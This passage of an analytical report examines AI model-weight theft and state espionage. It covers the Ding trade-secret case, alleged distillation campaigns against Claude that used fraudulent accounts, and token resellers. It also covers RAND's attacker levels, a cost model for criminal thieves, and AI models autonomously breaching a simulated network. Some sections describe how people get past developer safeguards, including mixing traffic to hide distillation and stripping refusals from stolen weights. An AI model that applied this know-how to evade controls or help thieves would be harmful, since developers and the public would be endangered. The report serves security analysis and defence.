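That phrase would also describe i-Soon, but that company delivered stolen mailboxes to officials, whereas Ding seems to have hoped to sell the state a computer built with Google's designs, or the use of one. His lawyer told the jury that he never used the files, transferred them or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). A defence lawyer's claim is weak evidence by itself, but the judge's ruling is consistent with it. So there is no good public evidence of a handoff in this case.

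In September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. Each of the seven theft counts carried up to ten years in prison, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria had sentenced Baratov to five years. Ding is appealing his remaining convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

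On October 19, 2026, two months after the acquittal, the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the Chinese investment firm MiraclePlus and on three entities connected to MiraclePlus. The law it used covers foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Officials could therefore punish the startup and its alleged backers without having to prove the allegations that had failed in court.

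### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. For example, a company that wants a model to write good software could send a rival's model 100,000 programming tasks, save the solutions and train its own model to produce similar ones. The company never sees the rival's weights, but its model gains some of the same skills at a fraction of the usual cost.

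Developers commonly distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. American developers object to competitors distilling their models, and their terms of use forbid it.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI made a similar complaint to American lawmakers the same month, The Express Tribune (2026) reported. In September, Anthropic published larger figures, which appear in Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026) and in an article by ThePrint.

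| Company accused | When | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count |
|---|---|---:|
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | More than 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Reported February 2026 | More than 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | More than 23 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | More than 151 million |

Traffic linked to Alibaba peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 accounts. At that peak, each account averaged roughly 860 exchanges a day, or one every 100 seconds around the clock, which no human customer would keep up.

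Anthropic says it traced the campaigns using internet addresses and other details of the requests, and traced DeepSeek's to particular researchers. It also noticed that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. This is good evidence that somebody wanted the newest capabilities, though ordinary customers also like to try new models. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's logs. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it used the findings to argue for restricting China's access to advanced chips, a policy it already supported.

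Moonshot also allegedly forwarded its customers' questions to Claude, presented the answers as coming from its own Kimi chatbot, and used the exchanges for training. Anthropic counted nearly 300,000 such requests in ten days, through 5,380 accounts.

Some of those customers seem to have worked for governments. One, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, asked Kimi whether a person tracked across hundreds of cameras in Chengdu was behaving abnormally. Traffic relayed through DeepSeek contained working login details for a Russian government database. If Anthropic is right, the copying sent both the surveillance question and the login details to an American company.

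The military user also shows how a state can benefit from distillation without taking part in it. An officer who uses Kimi benefits from whatever Moonshot copied, as any other customer does. When a company publishes its model's weights, as several Chinese developers do, an intelligence service can download them for free.

### "Likely with Chinese government awareness"

In September 2026 the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of words that AI models process, from American models since at least late 2024. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

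The agencies wrote that the companies did this "likely with Chinese government awareness". In American intelligence assessments, "likely" normally means a probability of 55 to 80 percent. Alleging awareness is also a much weaker claim than alleging tasking, as the US Treasury did in the case of Evil Corp's leader. A government that knows about the copying and does nothing would rate as "state-ignored" on Healey's scale. In their account of who was responsible, the agencies did not name a Chinese official or describe an order, a payment or a delivery to a government office.

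One of the warning's lists can't be right as written. It names 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. The 12 include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which weren't released until August and September 2025, long after R1. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3, in which case only the dates are wrong. The mistake doesn't disprove the main accusation, but it is a reason not to rely on the details.

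Anthropic had already accused three of the six companies, which gives the agencies' account at least some support. It is hard to say how independent the two accounts are, because distillation is easiest to see in the developers' own logs and the agencies may have relied on them.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. A spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique used by companies everywhere, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The foreign ministry also rejected the warning (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026).

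Distillation is common, as the commerce ministry said, and the American agencies called it legitimate and useful in research. In Xinhua's account, the ministry's spokesperson defended the technique in general but did not address the fake accounts or what the government knew.

### The token resellers

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so Chinese customers need a middleman, usually a "transfer station". This is a server outside China that forwards a customer's request to Anthropic through an account registered elsewhere and returns the reply. The customer pays in yuan through WeChat or Alipay.

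*Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman et al., 2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants sell access to models such as Claude and ChatGPT. Such sellers advertise openly on GitHub, Telegram and the shopping site Taobao.

Developers see the trade mainly as a tool of Chinese AI companies. Anthropic writes that one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests to make it harder to detect. Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, argues that this misreads the market, because most of the customers are students, professors, hobbyists and ordinary programmers. If so, the unrelated requests may have come from the network's other customers rather than being added as camouflage.

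Prices can be as low as a tenth of what Anthropic charges. According to Qian, sellers manage this by registering accounts in bulk to collect free trial credit, buying other people's unused allowances, and dividing a $200 monthly subscription among several users. Some of the accounts were bought with stolen credit cards, but nobody knows what share. Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, says resellers also send requests through companies' unprotected customer-support chatbots.

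Some sellers also cheat their customers. Researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, tested 17 of these services and found that many supplied a different model from the one advertised. A model that one service sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37 percent on a set of medical questions, while the real model scored nearly 84 percent. A company that distilled from such a service would be copying a model it hadn't chosen.

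The sellers can also make money from their customers' conversations. Every request and reply passes through the transfer station, which can keep a copy, and records of Claude solving real programming problems are useful training data. Several Chinese developers say the sellers use cheap access to attract customers and make their profit from the logs, but Qian could not verify how widely the logs are sold or to whom.

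According to Free Press Journal, Anthropic has since accused the Chinese company SenseTime of training on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors. Anthropic also accused MiniMax of running its own resale service through an undisclosed shell company.

### Are they like access brokers?

Like the access brokers who supply ransomware gangs, transfer stations sell a way into somebody else's system, depend on specialist suppliers, and have little reason to ask what the customer plans to do. An intelligence officer could buy Claude access from a transfer station, and the seller would probably never know who the buyer worked for.

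An access broker's customer can copy a company's files and lock its computers, but a transfer station's customer gets only answers from the model, as a paying customer in Singapore would. The developer loses money and control over who uses its product, but its model weights and other customers' data stay private.

The legal position is different too. Distillation is not in itself illegal, and the three American agencies complained that the companies had violated terms of use, for which a developer can close an account or sue. Paying with a stolen card is a crime whatever the account is for, and Feldman and the co-authors call the resale itself illegal. But sharing out a genuine subscription is very different from breaking into a developer's systems to steal from it.

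The sale of logs comes closest to criminal reselling, because the seller collects the data before looking for a buyer. But the alleged buyer is an AI company, and the secrets for sale mostly belong to the transfer station's own customers.

### Breaches by outsiders

Hackers have also broken into AI developers and their suppliers. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had gotten into an internal OpenAI discussion forum in early 2023 and taken details of the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, which outsiders cannot verify, so the company did not tell the FBI.

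In November 2025 OpenAI announced that somebody had stolen data from Mixpanel, a company that analysed how people used OpenAI's website for software developers. The data included customers' names and email addresses, which can make fake emails more convincing, but no conversations or passwords.

A breach in March 2026 looked more like ordinary extortion. Mercor, which hires experts to produce training data for AI developers, confirmed that it was one of the victims of a tampered version of LiteLLM, a popular open-source program. A group using the name Lapsus$ claimed to have Mercor's data and posted a sample. A supplier like Mercor may know what its customers are training their models to do, so a rival developer might value its files more than an extortionist would. But posting a sample publicly would make it harder to sell the data to a state in secret.

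Model weights have leaked at least once. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of LLaMA, which Meta had shared with approved researchers, on the forum 4chan. LLaMA was not the strongest model of its day. The weights were free to download, so any government could have obtained them without buying them.

### What would go unnoticed

These cases suggest that Chinese AI companies, at least, have found it easier to pay for a model's answers than to steal the model. A ministry allegedly paid i-Soon $10,000 or more for a single mailbox, while a transfer station sells access to a leading AI model at a discount. What intelligence services prefer is less clear, because the known buyers are companies, and their choices are weak evidence of what a spy agency would choose.

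Distillation works only on models that the attacker can query, so a state that wanted an unreleased model would need an insider, a break-in or a copy that someone else had stolen. All the campaigns that Anthropic described in September targeted models on general sale, not its more restricted Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

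The public record would probably be full of distillation even if weights were also being stolen, because distillation is easier to detect. Each of the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba passed through Anthropic's systems and gave the company another chance to notice. A thief has to copy the weights only once, and the developer still has the original. If the thief then runs the copy on private computers, the developer receives no traffic from it.

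Chhabria said the evidence showed that Ding's theft was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding kept the files in an account with the company he was stealing from, yet prosecutors did not charge him until March 2024, almost two years after the first uploads. A professional who took weights for an intelligence service would try to leave much less evidence. OpenAI's forum breach also shows that a developer can know about a theft for more than a year before the public does.

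## Contractor, reseller or end user: who would take model weights for a state

No public case shows a criminal passing an AI developer's weights to a state. Predictions about who might do it therefore rely on threat models, which describe likely attackers and their abilities, and on comparisons with thefts of other things.

### How RAND ranks attackers

Anthropic measures its security against a ranking in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The report ranks attackers in five levels by the money, skill and infrastructure behind an operation, and gives each level a matching level of security, from SL1 to SL5.

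| Level | Who typically operates at it |
|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyists, and better hackers making completely untargeted attacks |
| 2 | Professional individual hackers, and capable groups when the target is a low priority |
| 3 | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorists |
| 4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies, in their standard operations |
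| 5 | The most capable states, in the few operations they care about most |

An operation at the top level is comparable to one in which 1,000 specialists work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, the level of security needed to stop such an operation.

The researchers also listed 38 ways to get closer to a company's weights, including bribery, extortion and break-ins at suppliers. They judged that only eight were probably out of reach for criminals and insiders but feasible for states. But the scores assume an average technology company with basic security, and a method counts as feasible even if it only gets the thief part of the way.

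RAND's levels don't depend on who the customer is. A contractor using an intelligence service's tools would probably count as level 4. A ransomware crew that steals weights on its own would count as level 3, even if it then sold them to an intelligence service. That makes sense for choosing defences, which have to stop the thief regardless of who buys the weights. It is less useful for judging how much harm a theft could do, because a level 3 thief can supply the weights to a level 5 customer.

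### What developers' policies cover

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) distinguished between state and non-state thieves. It required Anthropic to protect a model's weights from non-state thieves if the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic expected to need protection against states only for more capable models, such as those that could substantially help a state's own weapons programme.

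If weapons are the only concern, this division works even when the thief sells to a state, because a model too weak to help a state build weapons is still too weak after the sale. But the policy set no firm threshold for hacking ability, which it listed as needing further assessment. A state could benefit from a model that is good at hacking even if it is no use for designing weapons.

The detailed rules of that period came closer to describing a hired criminal. They did not require Anthropic to be able to stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company, or about ten private groups with a state's resources or backing. A sufficiently skilled ransomware crew with an intelligence service behind it could be one of those private groups, but Anthropic still had to be able to stop an ordinary crew that later sold what it stole.

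Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, instead sets out recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. Under the strictest, developers of models that could do the work of large, top-tier research teams should make a strong argument that stolen weights would not make a catastrophe significantly more likely, even if the thieves were "backed by top-tier states". The policy suggests that this would take security roughly at SL4. RAND defines SL4 as stopping most standard state operations but not the top-priority ones, so a state that made the weights a top priority might still get them. Anthropic separately plans research into defences against the best-resourced attackers.

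OpenAI's "Critical" threshold depends on what a model can do, regardless of who might steal it. A model meets the threshold if, for example, it can attack hardened targets in new ways when given only a general goal. Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out this level of ability and had scaled up testing of its security controls.

Neither RAND's ranking nor Anthropic's policies has a separate category for a reseller, a criminal who steals independently and then sells to a state. He looks like any other criminal until he finds a buyer. Both the ranking and the policies more or less cover contractors as state-backed attackers.

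### The argument in five premises

For a criminal to serve a state by stealing weights, five things have to be true:

1. A state wants the weights.
2. It gains something by not stealing them itself.
3. A criminal can reach them.
4. The buyer and the seller can find and trust each other.
5. The weights are still worth having when they arrive.

The five premises are less likely to all be true than any one of them is. If each had a 70 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 17 percent. But the claim here is comparative, and a criminal who wants to use the weights himself also has to gain access to them, and then has to earn more with them than with a model he could rent or download.

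### What a state would want with weights

With the weights, a state could run a leading model on its own computers, without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. If the apparent Chinese military user who asked about a person in Chengdu had used a stolen copy, the question would not have been forwarded to Anthropic. The weights are also expensive to produce. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models.

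The public record includes cases of companies copying models' answers, but none of a state ordering anyone to steal weights. Even in the Yahoo case, the hackers who allegedly stole source code for the FSB probably wanted the code to get into users' email accounts.

A state might also prefer to steal know-how, because the techniques behind AI progress could help it build several models, while a set of weights is only one. A later RAND report extends the five levels to these techniques, which are spread across code, documents and people's heads and are much harder to contain than weights.

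But an intelligence service doesn't have to choose, and neither distillation nor know-how would quickly give it a model the developer hasn't released. The premise is therefore plausible but unproven, and it is strongest for unreleased models.

### Why a state might let someone else steal them

A state can disown a criminal, and it usually isn't legally responsible for the break-in if it only buys the weights after the theft. Relying on criminals also lets it save its best hacking tools for other targets. RAND points out that each use of a secret software flaw risks exposing it, and intelligence services want to use the same flaws many times.

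The main problem with hiring criminal hackers is that a leading AI developer is a very sensitive target. The cost comparison between hired and in-house hackers predicted that states would keep such jobs for their own officers. RAND also notes that a state with existing tools and infrastructure pays much less for one more operation than outsiders tend to estimate, so hiring saves less. A clumsy criminal could also alert the developer, which would then tighten its security against everyone.

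The prediction isn't perfect, since i-Soon's staff targeted the Pentagon's spy service. But that attempt failed completely, so it gives states little reason to assign the hardest targets to contractors.

The premise probably holds best for states with weaker intelligence services, which could buy weights they couldn't steal themselves. The few most capable services would welcome an offer of stolen weights, but they would be unwise to rely on getting one.

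### Whether criminals can reach them

Model weights are harder to steal than an email inbox. RAND estimated in 2024 that the weights of leading models took up terabytes, and a copy that large is easier to notice on its way out. In the publicly known break-ins at leading AI developers and their suppliers, outsiders took details from a discussion forum and data from suppliers, but no weights.

An insider is a more plausible thief. The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. Linwei Ding uploaded Google's documents for almost a year, and Peter Williams sold his employer's hacking tools for about three years. Either man could have worked with a criminal with the right contacts.

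Recruiting somebody suitable is difficult, though. The Silent Ransom Group's leader thought only one in ten of his recruits was useful, even though they just had to copy files in law offices. Employees who can copy weights are rarer and probably well paid, and they might report the offer.

This is currently the weakest premise for an outside crew acting alone. A contractor has a better chance if an intelligence officer can give him a password or a name.

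### Finding a buyer

Chen Cheng of i-Soon knew which officers to call, but the American soldier Cameron Wagenius and the Silent Ransom Group seem to have had no such contacts.

A seller who uses a broker doesn't need to know anyone in an intelligence service. Williams, for example, sold hacking tools to a Russian company that openly advertised for them. A similar company could presumably handle model weights, although none is publicly known to have done so.

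A seller of weights would also have trouble proving that they are real. He could let the buyer question the model, but a swindler could forward the questions to the developer's paid service and return its answers, much as the Chinese transfer stations do. An unreleased model might be easier to prove genuine, because the buyer could test it for abilities that no public model has.

An intelligence officer who can arrest the thief has much less need to trust him. If the FSB learned that a Moscow crew had a leading model's weights, it could demand them without paying. The crew would lose out, but the state would still get the weights. A handoff is therefore more plausible when the criminal lives in the country whose service wants the weights than when he is trying to sell them abroad.

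### How long stolen weights stay valuable

Unlike a stolen login, copied weights keep working after the developer discovers the theft, but they lose value as free models catch up.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* compares open models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones on an index of test scores. It finds that open models trail by about two to three and a half months, down from nearly ten around December 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found an average gap of four months since January 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in mid-2026 that recent open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier on hacking ability. That gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

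A reseller therefore has a few months to find a buyer, prove that the weights are real and agree on a price. A contractor has already agreed on a price, but his break-in may take so long that the model is no longer the best when he delivers it.

These gaps compare open models with closed ones that customers can already use. An unreleased model could stay ahead for longer. AISI warned that its figures did not predict whether open models would match the more recent jumps in hacking ability seen in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A state fighting a war might pay well for even three months' advantage.

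Distillation also affects the price of stolen weights. American security agencies say that several Chinese developers, some of which publish their weights, depend on distillation. If American companies stopped it, open models might fall further behind, and stolen weights would become more valuable, which could increase the temptation to steal them.

### Comparing the three roles: a worked example

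All the numbers in this example are invented. A criminal crew is considering stealing the weights of a leading model, and the break-in would cost it $400,000. The crew has a 10 percent chance of success on its own and a 20 percent chance as a contractor, because an intelligence officer would then provide information and tools. It counts an arrest as a loss of $10 million. For simplicity, the example ignores arrests after a failed break-in.

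A contractor gets an agreed $6 million on delivery. A reseller has a 30 percent chance of finding a state that will pay the same price. Until free models catch up, an end user earns $4 million more with the stolen model than he would have with a free one, but he has to spend $2 million on computers and people to run it.

| | Contractor | Reseller | End user |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Needed besides the break-in | An order | A buyer | Computers and staff |
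| Expected income with the weights | $6m | 30% × $6m = $1.8m | $4m |
| Cost of running the model | None | None | $2m |
| Expected cost of arrest | 5% × $10m = $0.5m | 10% × $10m = $1m | 10% × $10m = $1m |
| **Value of having the weights** | **$5.5m** | **$0.8m** | **$1m** |
| Chance of getting them | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **Value of trying, after the $0.4m cost** | **$0.7m** | **−$0.32m** | **−$0.3m** |

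With these numbers, only the contractor would plan the theft. The reseller would need an 83 percent chance of a sale to break even, and a reseller that sure of a buyer would be in nearly the same position as a contractor.

The calculation changes if a crew breaks into a company for some other reason and happens to find weights. The break-in is already done, so both selling the weights and using them would be worth something. Using them is worth slightly more in this case, but selling would be worth more if the chance of a sale were above one in three. The claim that criminals are more likely to sell weights than to use them therefore depends heavily on whether they know a buyer.

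The end user's extra $4 million may be too high an estimate. RAND points out that to run stolen weights, a thief needs only the model's design, which he might work out from the weights, and enough computing power. But most fraudsters don't need the best model and can rent a good one. Anthropic's September report on misuse of its services (Anthropic, 2026) includes financially motivated criminals among the users it describes.

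An extortion crew could also demand a ransom from the developer, a more familiar option. If the crew asked for $20 million and had a 28 percent chance of being paid, the share of ransomware victims who paid in 2025, it could expect $5.6 million. Allowing for the same risk of arrest as the reseller lowers that to $4.6 million, almost six times the value of looking for a state buyer. The crew might try both, but a state would probably pay less once the developer knew about the theft. If the developer refused to pay and the crew published the weights, every government could download them for free.

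A contractor is fairly clearly more likely than an end user to take model weights for a state. An ordinary extortion crew might well prefer a ransom to selling the weights or using them.

### Selling only the way in

A criminal could also help a state without accessing the weights himself. He might sell a login at one of the developer's suppliers, which the state's own hackers would then use to steal the weights.

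Stealing and selling a login is much easier for the criminal than stealing model weights, because he needs to break into only one poorly protected supplier. He doesn't have to copy terabytes, prove that a model is genuine or know what the login might lead to. He can sell the login to an anonymous buyer in an existing market, as access brokers do every day. One such broker, Aleksei Volkov, asked for at most $1,000 up front.

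It also suits the state, which can keep the most sensitive work for its own officers. Cisco Talos has reported a similar division of labour between the hacker UNC5174 and Chinese state groups.

However, a supplier's login may not give a spy useful access. The company that recruits experts to produce training data has no obvious need for access to the weights. Following RAND's recommendations for SL3 would also block many routes from one system to another, by keeping weights on dedicated machines and letting staff use them only through software that makes copying difficult. Buying a login is also risky for a spy, because a broker who sells the same login to a ransomware gang could quickly ruin a covert operation.

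A state can buy many cheap logins and discard the useless ones, though, and it could pay a broker extra not to sell to anyone else. Selling logins seems the most likely way for a criminal to help a state get weights, because it requires the least from him. The state's involvement would also be hard to recognise. Investigators might find the supplier's infected computer, identify a common criminal program and close the case without realising that someone else had used the stolen login.

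### Hired hackers when AI can break in

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, describes two OpenAI models that broke into a simulated company network without human help. The network had strong defences and no deliberately planted weakness. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50.

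The simulated company did sensitive commercial research, which makes the test more relevant to an AI developer than most. But Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists important limits:

- The models' safeguards were off.
- Automated protection was running, but no people or AI systems were responding to the attack.
- Some Windows security features were off, and the software lacked the latest updates.
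- A setup error let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.
- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.

The models also only had to gain control of the research section's Windows systems and did not have to copy terabytes out of the section unnoticed.

Safeguards would constrain a thief less than an ordinary customer, because someone who had stolen the weights could run the model without the developer's filters and could probably train away much of its tendency to refuse. This is the strongest argument that a criminal would use the weights rather than sell them, since a few months with the world's best automated hacker could be worth far more than the $4 million in the example.

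Cheap AI hacking could reduce states' need for hired hackers. A state that can attack a network for a few hundred dollars has little reason to pay i-Soon $10,000 for a mailbox. Using a model also avoids the risk that a hired hacker will demand protection, commit fraud on the side or sell a second copy of the stolen data. An intelligence officer using a commercial model would risk its developer noticing, but he could run an open-weight model privately. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, one such model turned published security fixes for a popular browser into working attacks before users received the updates.

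The same tools could also make criminals more useful to states. With AI, a group that RAND would have placed at level 3 might soon manage operations that used to require level 4. Even if break-ins become easy, a state may still prefer that somebody else gets caught, so that it can deny involvement.

AI models have not yet made human hacking experts obsolete. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested the model on real software and hardware. It solved 39 percent of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones. AISI did not measure how much the two models it tested would help a human attacker, which would best show whether they replace hackers or make them more capable.

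The most likely effect is that states will value hacking skill less as models provide more of it. They will still need criminals for things a model can't easily provide, such as a stolen login, an employee who takes bribes or a person willing to walk into an office. That would mean less work for contractors like i-Soon and more business for people who sell access.

### What developers could watch for

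A developer that finds a criminal infection at a supplier, or a supplier's login for sale, should consider that a state might be the buyer. It can't tell from the low price who bought the login. It could check whether anyone later used the login with different tools, especially after a quiet period, because Cisco Talos spotted one criminal group taking over from another that way.

The files an intruder ignores can also be a clue. An extortionist usually wants customer records, contracts and anything embarrassing. An intruder who passes over these and looks for research files probably has a buyer in mind, or hopes to find one. An extortion crew that shows a convincing sample and then stops negotiating might have given up or sold the files to someone else.

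RAND recommends that companies keep weights in a few closely monitored places, limit who can reach them and place decoys that would expose a thief. Somebody also has to read the monitoring records, since even Ding's uploads to Google's own cloud service went on for months. Employees need a safe way to report offers of money. More than one person should be able to investigate a leak, because the investigator may be responsible for it, as Williams was when his employer put him in charge of the investigation.

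Developers could also test the services that resell AI models. If a service offered a model that behaved like one the developer had not released, the developer would have good reason to suspect theft.

Finally, a developer shouldn't assume that a theft is harmless to national security just because the thief works alone. OpenAI's executives may have been right that a private individual broke into the company's discussion forum in 2023, but such a person can still look for a foreign buyer afterwards, as Wagenius allegedly did.
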